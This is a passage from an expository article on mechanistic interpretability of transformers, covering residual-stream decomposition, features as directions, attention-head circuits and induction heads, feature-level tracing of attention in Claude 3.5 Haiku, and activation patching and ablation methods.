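# Mechanistic interpretability of transformers: reading circuits, finding features that share neurons, and testing them by editing

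## What a transformer computes, and what it means to read it

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network works by identifying which internal parts produce a given output, what those parts represent, and how they connect. It is needed because engineers write only the training procedure, which adjusts the network's parameters, or weights (often billions of numbers), until the outputs are good. Nobody writes the resulting algorithm, and the weights come with no description of it. Behavioural testing shows what a model does on the inputs someone thought to try. Mechanistic researchers study the computation itself in the hope, so far only partly fulfilled, of predicting and controlling what the model does on other inputs.

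Most of this work now concerns transformers, the network design behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other large language models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that transformers are comparatively easy to analyse because their structure is modular and their parts pass information along by addition.

### One sentence through the model

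A decoder-only transformer, the kind behind chatbots, computes a score for every possible next piece of a text. Given "The capital of France is", a good model should give "Paris" a high score. The computation at each position in the text can use only that position and earlier ones. To write a whole answer, software picks a next piece, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Software first cuts the text into tokens, words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. Here there are five, one per word. The model has a learned vector, the embedding, for each token in the vocabulary. A token's embedding is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream is a running vector that every layer adds its output to and every later layer reads from. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical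 Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which set out this way of looking at transformers.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 in OpenAI's GPT-3), each with an attention part and an MLP part. The attention part moves information between positions, using several attention heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head computes weights over the current and earlier positions, averages the vectors there using those weights, and adds a transformed version of the result to the stream at the current position. At "is", for example, a head might put most of its weight on "France" and copy over a representation of the country. One matrix product, the QK circuit, determines where a head attends, and another, the OV circuit, determines what it copies.

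The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Each row of $W_1$ holds the weights for a sum over the entries of the stream vector $h$. Applying the nonlinear function $\sigma$ to that sum gives the activation of one neuron. The simplest choice of $\sigma$, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. The neuron multiplies its column of $W_2$ by its activation and adds the product to the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. In the example, some neurons at "is" might respond to the combination of "capital" and "France" and add a vector that favours "Paris".

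That account is simplified. Barez and colleagues summarise evidence that attention mostly routes information and MLPs often retrieve facts. In a real model, though, many components can share one job. Many current models also use more complex MLPs than the formula above.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the stream at the last position into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

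### Why the parts of a sum come apart

Write $h_0$ for the embedding, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ for what the attention heads and the MLP of layer $k$ add to the stream. After $L$ layers the stream is

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)$$

and because the unembedding is a matrix multiplication, it distributes over the sum:

$$\text{logits} = W_U h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (W_U a_k + W_U m_k)$$

So the score for "Paris" is a sum with one number for each component. Suppose (the figures are invented) that it comes to 11, of which the embedding supplies 0.5, one head in the middle of the model 3, one MLP layer 6, and everything else together 1.5. A researcher would then look first at that head and that MLP layer. Each layer's contribution can be split further. Standard code computes all the heads of a layer in one operation, but Elhage and colleagues showed that this is mathematically the same as running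 each head alone and adding up the results. A single neuron's output is also one term in its layer's sum.

Even the first term, $W_U h_0$, can be interpreted. It carries the current token to the output with no layer in between, so it can encode at most which tokens tend to follow which. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama" after "Barack".

The sum separates only direct contributions. A head in layer 3 may add nothing directly to the score for "Paris" and still write something that a neuron in layer 20 depends on, and since neurons are nonlinear, such indirect effects don't just add up. Another complication is layer normalisation, a rescaling step that the model applies whenever a layer reads from the stream. For a fixed input the scale is just a number, so Elhage and colleagues treat it as a reweighting and fold the rest of the operation into neighbouring weights. This makes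 paths that run through different layers hard to compare.

Some newer models also replace the single stream with several. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report, describes a language model with four parallel streams and learned mixing between them in place of plain addition. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability methods assume one stream. They trained a 781-million-parameter multi-stream model, set pairs of streams to zero, and restored one stream at a time. In one pair, restoring one stream undid about 75% of the damage to the output and restoring the other undid about 81%, on average across layers. In another pair, one stream did clearly more than the other. For any given input, the layers' outputs still add up, but each now reaches the end through its own mixing weights, so methods built for one stream may not carry over unchanged.

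### Features, circuits and universality

We can know which component matters without knowing what it represents. The usual starting point for studying what components represent is *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which predates the work on language models. It studies InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and makes three claims, which it calls speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study and understand. The third, called universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks.

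Their main example was the curve detector. An early layer of InceptionV1 contains a family of ten neurons that respond to curved boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, each responding most strongly to a different orientation. Olah and colleagues offered seven lines of evidence. Optimising an image to excite one of these neurons produces curves. The photographs that excite it most contain curves at the expected angle, and drawn curves excite it too. As such a photograph is rotated, the neuron gradually stops responding and the next one in the family starts. The other three lines of evidence concern how the weights build the detector, which later neurons use it, and whether weights set by hand can do the same job.

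In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) closely studied a single neuron of the family. Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand without seeing the neuron's activations, and the labels separated well by activation strength. But the neuron is active in about 11% of cases, mostly weakly, and many of the weak cases were labelled "unrelated". When the researchers weighted cases by their contribution to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves made up 55%. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, partly because they found faint curves when they looked more closely at many of the "unrelated" images. They also found that barely visible changes to a drawn curve could change the activation by several standard deviations. "Curve detector" is therefore a good description of the neuron's typical behaviour, but it doesn't reliably predict the response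 to a particular image.

Many readers reasonably find the wiring evidence stronger. A 5×5 grid of weights connects an earlier, cruder curve detector to a later one of the same orientation, and the positive weights lie along a curve. Earlier detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit the later one. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used this understanding to set the weights of an artificial version by hand. Its responses approximated those of the real neurons across a range of radii and orientations, which would be hard to achieve with an explanation that was badly wrong.

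Universality had the least evidence behind it. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors in several other vision networks, but called the evidence "anecdotal". Six years later, Barez and colleagues divided the claim in two. There is decent support for the view that different models arrive at similar algorithms and recurring patterns, but less for the view that their internal representations converge, because the similarity measures behind it have proved fragile.

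Olah and colleagues recognized that some neurons are harder to interpret than curve detectors. One neuron in the same network responds to both cats and cars, and they already saw such polysemantic neurons as a major obstacle.

### Networks as compiled programs

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) compares the field's aim to reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions from its compiled form alone.

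| Compiled program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Program binary | Parameters |
| Processor or virtual machine | Network architecture |
| Memory | Activations |
| Variable | Neuron or feature direction |

A language model accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to learn its behaviour by trying them all, because the number grows exponentially with the length of the text. The same is true of an operating system, but people can reverse engineer one because its code is a finite description of what it does on every input. A network's parameters are also a finite description, so people could study a network the same way if they can read its parameters.

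A reverse engineer has to divide a program's memory into variables before its instructions make sense. An instruction such as `y = x + 5` means little to someone who doesn't know what `x` and `y` hold. A network's weights are hard to interpret for the same reason, since understanding a weight requires knowing what the activations on either side of it represent. Olah argues that dividing activations into parts that make sense on their own may be the central task of mechanistic interpretability.

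The analogy is weakest here. A programmer puts the variables in a program, but whether a trained network has anything equally discrete is an empirical question. Olah concedes that even defining "feature" is hard. If a feature is a property that people can name, the definition excludes anything a network represents that people have no word for. If a feature is any function of the input, an arbitrary mixture such as "car or cat" also counts. Olah prefers to describe features as the independent units into which a representation decomposes, and admits that this is fuzzy.

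### A feature as a direction

Imagine a layer with just two neurons, so that every activation is a point $(x, y)$ on a plane. Suppose the layer represents two properties of a noun, plural and female, along these directions:

$$\text{plural} = (0.8,\ 0.6) \qquad \text{female} = (-0.6,\ 0.8)$$

Let the plural direction be $(0.8,\ 0.6)$ and the female direction be $(-0.6,\ 0.8)$. Both have length 1, and they are perpendicular. If "queens" has 2 units of plural and 1 unit of female, its activation is $2 \times (0.8, 0.6) + 1 \times (-0.6, 0.8) = (1.0,\ 2.0)$. "Kings" has 2 units of plural and −1 unit of female, so its activation is $(2.2,\ 0.4)$.

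Neither neuron stands for either property, and going from "queens" to "kings" changes the activations of both. To read a property, we multiply the activation by the property's direction, entry by entry, and add up the products. For "queens", this gives $0.8 \times 1.0 + 0.6 \times 2.0 = 2$ for plural and $-0.6 \times 1.0 + 0.8 \times 2.0 = 1$ for female. We can also change a property by moving the activation along its direction. Subtracting 2 units of the female direction from "queens" gives exactly "kings". In this sense, a direction can be something like a variable whose value we can read and overwrite.

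There is no reason to expect the directions to line up with single neurons in the residual stream, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that touches it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Inside an MLP layer, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to align with individual neurons, but they often don't. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model may also represent more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly.

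The idea that concepts correspond to directions is also a hypothesis. There is good evidence that some do, including many successful attempts to detect or change a property along a single direction. Barez and colleagues also list quite a few counterexamples, including features that need several dimensions, and treat the idea as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

### Two meanings of "high-level"

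Researchers use "high-level" to mean either that a feature appears late in the network or that it is abstract, representing a concept rather than a particular word or surface pattern. In an image classifier, the two mostly go together. Early layers detect edges and curves, later layers detect dog heads, and the output is a category such as a breed of dog. A language model's output is the next token, which is about as concrete as anything in the model, so there is reason to expect abstraction to rise through the layers and then fall before the end.

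*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, a method that lists, for each layer, the words that the current activation makes the model more likely to produce, on average over many contexts. When the researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lists for the middle layers included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the last few layers, the lists switched to the predicted next token. In roughly the first third of the model, they were mostly noise, but this may reflect the method as much as the model, because the method can only detect content that bears on words the model could produce.

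*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) similarly reports that different languages share a common space in the middle layers, with decoding into a specific language coming later. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found that representations from intermediate layers often did better than those from the final layer across 32 text-embedding tasks. The explanation in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) is that a model first builds a full representation of the text and then narrows it down to a prediction.

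This is why people looking for abstract features usually start around the middle of the model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, took activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet partly for this reason, and partly because the residual stream is smaller than the MLP layer and so takes less compute to work with. They found features that respond to the same concept in several languages and in images. This shows that the middle layer contains abstract features, but not that other layers have fewer, because they analysed only that one.

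### The order of the work

To explain some behaviour of a transformer, a researcher can begin by reading the weights, since attention heads are close enough to linear that their weights alone reveal a good deal. The researcher then finds the components the behaviour depends on by changing activations and watching the output. Describing those components means choosing units, which may be neurons, directions or something learned from data, and tracing how they influence one another from the input tokens to the logits. The resulting explanation is a set of predictions, which the researcher tests by editing either the activations while the model runs or the weights. The researcher must then judge what a successful edit proves, since an edit can have the intended effect even when the explanation is wrong. In practice, people go back and forth between these steps, and a bad choice of units can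 invalidate the later ones.

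## Reading attention heads from the weights

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues worked out how to read attention heads from their weights, using models small enough to study completely. The models have no MLP layers and at most two attention layers, typically with 12 heads per layer and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. The equations leave out biases and layer normalisation.

### Two matrices per head

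A head has four weight matrices. Three of them, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, convert the residual stream vector $x_i$ at each position $i$ into a query, a key and a value, which are short vectors (64 entries in these models). The dot product of the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ is the attention score $s_{ij}$. The softmax function turns position $i$'s scores with itself and all earlier positions into attention weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to 1. The head averages the values using those weights, and its fourth matrix, $W_O$, converts the average back into a vector the same size as $x_i$.

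Written as single expressions, these steps use the four matrices only in pairs:

$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j) = x_i^\top\, W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

$$\text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

The QK circuit, $W_{QK}$, determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, $W_{OV}$, determines what it writes. Queries, keys and values are only intermediate results. Multiplying $W_Q$ by an invertible matrix and undoing the change in $W_K$ leaves the head's behavior unchanged, so the individual entries of a query have no fixed meaning.

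Both products are 768 × 768 matrices, but each has rank at most 64 because everything passes through a vector of 64 numbers. The rank is the number of independent directions a matrix can pass on. A head can therefore copy information from at most 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions and write to at most 64, so two heads can easily use the same stream without affecting each other.

The two circuits can be studied separately. If two positions give the same weight to an earlier token, the head copies the same information from it to both. Elhage and colleagues suggest imagining two runs of the model, recording every attention pattern in the first and holding those patterns fixed in the second. In the second run, the logits of an attention-only model are a linear function of the input tokens, so all the nonlinearity is in how the model computes the patterns.

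### Models as sums of paths

A model with no layers just embeds the current token and unembeds it:

$$T = W_U W_E$$

where the columns of $W_E$ are the token embeddings. The product is a table with a score for every pair of current and next token, and at best it approximates the bigram table of which tokens tend to follow which. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 it generally can't store that table exactly, since the product's rank is at most the dimension of the stream, one of several rank bounds set out in *Paying Attention to Facts* (2025).

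An attention layer adds a factor in the middle. Let $A \otimes W$ mean "mix the vectors across positions with the weights $A$, and multiply each vector by $W$", and let $\mathrm{Id}$ mean "change nothing". With heads numbered $n$, the one-layer model is

$$T = (\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U)\Big(\mathrm{Id} + \sum_n A^{(n)} \otimes W_{OV}^{(n)}\Big)(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_E)$$

$$\phantom{T} = \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E \;+\; \sum_n A^{(n)} \otimes W_U W_{OV}^{(n)} W_E$$

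The first line has one factor per stage of the model. Multiplying it out gives one term for each path from input token to logits, so Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion. The term for the direct path is the bigram table, and each head adds one more term.

In a one-layer model the heads read the embeddings directly, so the attention scores also come from a table over tokens, $W_E^\top W_{QK}^{(n)} W_E$. Each head therefore amounts to two tables. One gives the score between any current token and any earlier token. The other gives how much attending to an earlier token changes the logit of each possible next token. Large entries in both tables make a skip-trigram, a pattern of the form "earlier token … current token, next token". For example, Elhage and colleagues found "Israel … K, nes", where "K" and "nes" begin "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

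The tables also reveal mistakes. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a head gives half its attention to "keep" when the current token is either "in" or "at", and that full attention to "keep" would add 4 to the logit of "mind" and 3 to that of "bay". The head then adds 2 to "mind" and 1.5 to "bay" after both "keep … in" and "keep … at", because what it copies doesn't depend on the current token. A head that promotes "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must therefore also promote "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues often saw such "bugs" in trained heads, and you can predict them from the weights without running the model.

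Most of the heads mainly copy. When a head attends to a token, it raises that token's logit, and it attends mostly to tokens that could plausibly come next. Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to detect copying automatically. An eigenvector is an input that a matrix only multiplies by a number, called the eigenvalue. In the table $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue is roughly a group of tokens that raise one another's logits. A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, but 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model had strongly positive ones. The calculation takes little compute because the non-zero eigenvalues are the same as those of a 64 × 64 matrix obtained by multiplying the factors in a different order. Positive eigenvalues don't prove that a head copies, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower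 the logits of some attended tokens.

Whether we now understand the one-layer model depends partly on what "understand" means. No algorithm remains hidden, but a single expanded table has about 2.5 billion entries, too many for anyone to keep in mind. A weight can also be near zero just because another head already has the same effect.

### How heads combine

With a second layer, the product has two attention factors. Using $m$ for first-layer heads and $n$ for second-layer heads, it expands to

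$$T = \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_{\text{all heads } r} A^{(r)} \otimes W_U W_{OV}^{(r)} W_E + \sum_{m,n} A^{(n)}A^{(m)} \otimes W_U W_{OV}^{(n)} W_{OV}^{(m)} W_E$$

With 12 heads per layer, that is 1 direct path, 24 single-head terms and 144 terms for pairs of heads. The second-layer attention patterns also become more complicated, because those heads read a stream that the first layer has already changed. A later head can use an earlier head's output in three ways:

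- In Q-composition, the output goes into the later head's query, so it affects what the head matches against.
- In K-composition, it goes into the key, so it affects which positions match.
- In V-composition, it goes into the value, so the later head passes on what the earlier one has already moved.

V-composition produces the 144 pair terms. Each term acts like an attention head, called a "virtual attention head", with attention pattern $A^{(n)}A^{(m)}$ and OV circuit $W_{OV}^{(n)}W_{OV}^{(m)}$. Two heads that each look one token back would together move information two tokens forward. When Elhage and colleagues removed these terms from their two-layer model while keeping the attention patterns fixed, the loss barely changed. They suspect that virtual heads matter more in larger models, where there are many more of them.

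Q- and K-composition don't appear as separate terms in the logits because they act inside the attention patterns. With $x$ now standing for the embeddings, the score of a second-layer head is

$$s_{ij}^{(n)} = x_i^\top W_{QK}^{(n)} x_j \;+\; \sum_m \sum_{l \le j} A^{(m)}_{jl}\; x_i^\top W_{QK}^{(n)} W_{OV}^{(m)} x_l \;+\; \dots$$

The first term compares the tokens at positions $i$ and $j$. The second term, K-composition, compares the token at $i$ with a token at $l$ that an earlier head has copied to $j$. The omitted terms have an earlier head on the query side or on both sides.

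We can find out which heads compose by comparing the size of a product such as $W_{QK}^{(n)} W_{OV}^{(m)}$ with the sizes of its two factors. The product is close to zero if the later head doesn't read from the directions that the earlier one writes to. Elhage and colleagues first reported that the only significant composition in their two-layer model was K-composition with one first-layer head. They later found a bug in the code behind that result. The corrected version still shows this K-composition, but two of the second-layer heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

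### The induction head, step by step

The heads that use this K-composition turned out to be induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" occurred earlier and the current token is A, they raise the logit of B. For example, after "A B C A", the model should predict B.

| Position | Token | What the first-layer head adds | Score from the final A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing useful | 0 |
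| 2 | B | "the previous token was A" | 5 |
| 3 | C | "the previous token was B" | 0 |
| 4 | A | "the previous token was C" | 0 |

The first-layer head is a previous-token head. It attends from each position to the one before and writes that earlier token's identity into the residual stream, in directions that the second head's keys read. At position 4, the second head forms its query from the current token, A. Its keys encode the token before each position, so the query matches the key at position 2, where the preceding token is also A. With the invented scores in the table, the softmax gives position 2 about 98% of the attention. The second head's OV circuit then copies the token at position 2 itself, B, which raises B's logit.

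A head in a single layer can't do this, because its key at position 2 depends only on B and the position, not on the A that came before. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) cites a proof that one layer of a standard transformer is not enough. One-layer models can handle a special case that depends on how the text is split into tokens. " Ralph" with a leading space may be one token, while "Ralph" without it is two, "R" and "alph". A head at "R" can then attend to the earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph".

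The evidence for this mechanism in the small model is good. The mechanism predicts that induction heads should work even on nonsense, and they did when Elhage and colleagues gave the model a random sequence of tokens three times in a row. It also predicts strongly positive eigenvalues in both the OV circuit (for copying) and the K-composition term (for matching identical tokens), and all the induction heads had them. The way the researchers had found the heads didn't guarantee this, since composition can be strong without having positive eigenvalues.

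Models can form induction heads in more than one way. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports signs of a version based on Q-composition in GPT-2, which adds position information to the residual stream. In this version, the first head finds the earlier A and copies its position to the current token. The second head shifts that position forward by one and attends there. Two models that behave identically on repeated text may therefore need different explanations.

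### Do induction heads drive in-context learning?

Language models get better at predicting a text as they see more of it, and they can pick up a new task from examples in the prompt. People call both in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, including ones that match similar rather than identical tokens, might account for most in-context learning. They measured it by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token.

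"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" follows 34 models through training. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning appeared suddenly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The difference in loss between early and late tokens rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on, in the geometric mean. Induction heads formed in the same window. Neither change happened in one-layer models.

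Two interventions strengthen the evidence that induction heads produce in-context learning in small models. Olsson and colleagues first changed the architecture so that each key was a learned mixture of the keys at its own position and the one before, which makes induction possible in a single layer. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. The researchers also used ablation, running trained models with one head removed, and found that almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models came from the induction heads.

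They had no ablations for their largest models, and they graded their evidence accordingly:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

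For large models, the argument rests mostly on timing. But the sudden change may be the point at which a model first learns to combine heads, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. The researchers also had only 15 snapshots of each large model's training. They did find heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that copy random sequences and also do something more abstract. One attends to the matching word in another language when the model translates. Another, given lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category. These examples make the wider claim plausible but don't show how much of in-context learning such heads account for.

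Later ablations in larger models count against the broad version of the claim. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact encoding of the task. Adding that encoding to another run can make the model perform the task without examples. Each test prompt contained ten examples of a task, followed by an eleventh for the model to answer. The two kinds of head overlap somewhat, so when Yin and Steinhardt removed one kind, they kept the top heads of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads reduced it much more.

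On Olsson's measure, the difference in loss between late and early tokens, the result was reversed in the medium and large models. Induction heads mattered more there, though their advantage shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind of head did no more than removing random heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same split between the two measures in three further models, where removing induction heads did more damage later in the text. So induction heads probably matter for predicting the later parts of a long text, but in larger models they are not the main mechanism for learning a task from examples. They may help the main mechanism develop, since Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads start out in training as induction heads and then change, and never saw the reverse.

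### Where the weights stop being enough

The clearest gap in the 2021 framework is the MLP layers. We can extend a path as far as the input of a first-layer neuron. $W_1 W_E$ gives the effect of the current token on the neuron, and $W_1 W_{OV}^{(n)} W_E$ gives the effect of a token that head $n$ attends to. The neuron then applies a nonlinear function, so we can't extend the path through it by multiplying matrices. To go further, we have to know what the neuron represents. Heads in later layers also take MLP outputs as input, so the share of a large model that attention-only methods can explain is smaller than the share of its parameters in attention layers.

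The number of paths is another difficulty. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads, so there are $13^{12}$, or about 23 trillion, paths through attention alone. Most presumably matter very little, but the expansion doesn't show which.

Attention patterns are also nonlinear. The QK circuit gives scores, and the softmax makes the attention each position gets depend on the scores of all the others. In the "A B C A" example, a score of 5 against three scores of 0 got 98% of the attention. Against a thousand scores of 0, it would get about 13%. Many current models also use rotary position encoding, which changes the comparison between query and key according to the distance between the two tokens. *RoVE* (2026) writes out the one-layer expansion for this case and notes that the OV circuit is still a single fixed matrix. However, the attention scores no longer come from one table over pairs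 of tokens.

Attention patterns on real text aren't a safe substitute for reading the weights either. An induction head's pattern correctly shows that the head attended to the token after the earlier A, but not that it depended on a previous-token head to find that token. Someone who looked only at the patterns could easily dismiss the previous-token head as irrelevant.

### The same circuits in terms of features

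Elhage and colleagues expressed their framework in tokens and eigenvalues because in 2021 they had no way to extract features that share neurons. Olah restated it with features in a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), which is meant to be read like preliminary results at a lab meeting. For a feature $X$, such as "this token is Sally", he defines two related features. $\text{prev}(X)$ means that $X$ was present at the previous token, and $\text{say}(X)$ makes the model more likely to produce an output with $X$.

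A copying head's OV circuit turns $X$ into $\text{say}(X)$, and a previous-token head's OV circuit turns $X$ into $\text{prev}(X)$. An induction head has the OV circuit of a copying head and a QK circuit that gives a high score when the query contains $X$ and the key contains $\text{prev}(X)$. More elaborate induction heads also match the token before that, so the score is higher when the same token $Y$ is one position before the query and two positions before the key.

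This explains why the eigenvalue test worked. In a small model, token embeddings are roughly the simplest features $X$, and the unembedding directions are roughly the matching $\text{say}(X)$. If a head copies, the table from one to the other is nearly diagonal, with large positive entries where the input and output tokens are the same, so its eigenvalues are positive. In a large model, the important features in the middle layers needn't correspond to single tokens, so a table over the vocabulary can miss what a head is copying.

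Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, applied the idea to attention scores in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, to split the stream at the query and key positions. Suppose the query position contains features with directions $f_a$ and activations $\alpha_a$, and the key position contains features with directions $g_b$ and activations $\beta_b$. Because the score is linear in each side separately, it becomes a sum over pairs:

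$$s = \sum_{a,b} \alpha_a \beta_b\; f_a^\top W_{QK}\, g_b \;+\; \text{terms for biases and reconstruction error}$$

Sorting these terms by size shows which pairs of features made the head attend. To see what this attention did, Kamath and colleagues also computed each head's contribution to every link between features in an attribution graph, which maps how features influence one another on one prompt.

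One prompt from Kamath and colleagues mentions Aunt Sally and later stops after another "Aunt", which Haiku correctly completes with "Sally". The heads that carried "Sally" forward had high attention scores because they favoured names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers then suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the input to these heads' keys. Haiku then predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". This required changing roughly 3 to 10% of the heads, which they think is because other heads take over when one stops attending. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough.

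They also looked at how "Aunt" reached the first "Sally". In the toy model, the previous-token head attends by position. In Haiku, the corresponding heads' scores came mostly from pairing a "first name" feature on the query side with a "title before a name" feature on the key side. Position probably matters too, but they left that open. When the aunt was called Mary Sue, two separate feature pairs increased attention to "Sue". One paired "Mary" with "token after Mary", the $X$ and $\text{prev}(X)$ pair from Olah's note, and the other paired "name of an aunt or uncle" with itself. The model uses the textbook mechanism along with others that depend on meaning.

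The method also revealed an unexpected mechanism that Haiku uses when asked whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another set does so when they don't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers found no clear evidence that Haiku works out the colour of a banana and compares it with "yellow". The same heads behaved similarly when the question was whether 18 + 5 = 23.

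These explanations still cover only attention scores. Why a head attends to one position can depend on why it doesn't attend to another, and Kamath and colleagues have to look for such effects by hand. They also name each head after what it does on one prompt, and don't expect the label to hold generally. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool for examining heads across the whole range of a model's data, which should make such labels easier to check. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead splits the space in which queries and keys interact into a few low-rank parts that people can interpret.

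A sum over feature pairs can explain only what its features capture. Kamath and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and found that its heads picked out the right option through "correct answer" features on "1945". They couldn't establish how Haiku had recognised 1945 as correct, because reconstruction error obscured the inputs from other tokens.

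## Locating a circuit by changing activations

The smallest GPT-2 model has trillions of paths through its attention heads, so nobody can find the important ones by reading only the weights. Researchers instead use activation patching, in which they copy an activation from one run of the model into another and measure how the output changes.

### One patch, worked through

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes activation patching as three runs. The first uses a clean prompt, and the second uses a corrupted prompt that lacks the information the behaviour depends on. The third repeats one of these runs but overwrites a single component's activation with its value from the other run. The model then recomputes everything downstream of the patch as usual.

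Suppose we want to know how a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". We can create the corrupted prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. Both prompts have the same grammar and require a name at the end, so a patch mostly preserves those features. The metric $m$ is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", so a head that raises both logits equally doesn't change it.

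With invented numbers, patching one head in both directions might give:

| Prompt | Patch | $m$ | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 3 | |
| Corrupted | None | −3 | |
| Clean | Head's corrupted activation | 1.2 | (3 − 1.2) / 6 = 0.3 lost |
| Corrupted | Head's clean activation | −2.4 | (−2.4 + 3) / 6 = 0.1 recovered |

The 6 is the gap between the two unpatched runs. Dividing by it makes scores comparable across prompts and models.

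Noising puts a head's corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the head is necessary for a behaviour. Denoising puts the head's clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether the head is sufficient. The two tests can give opposite results. If a behaviour needs two heads together, corrupting either one destroys it, but restoring only one in a corrupted run doesn't bring it back. If either head is enough by itself, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting one has no effect.

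Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus an interaction term, which measures how much the head's effect depends on the rest of the model. In the example, 1.8 = 0.6 + 1.2. They ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by each effect. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 on a grammar task whose prompts differed only in one singular or plural word, and 0.92 on sentences like the one above with the names swapped. When the corrupted prompts used three unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. The choice between noising and denoising hardly matters for closely matched prompts, but otherwise it can greatly change which heads rank as most important.

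### Zero, mean or another prompt

Ablating a component means replacing its activation. Zero ablation replaces it with zero. If a head writes roughly the same vector on every input, later layers may rely on that vector, and zeroing it can break computations unrelated to the task. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a set of reference prompts, so it removes what varies between those prompts and keeps what is constant. Resampling ablation uses the component's activation from one other prompt, as in noising, so the replacement is always a value the component really produces.

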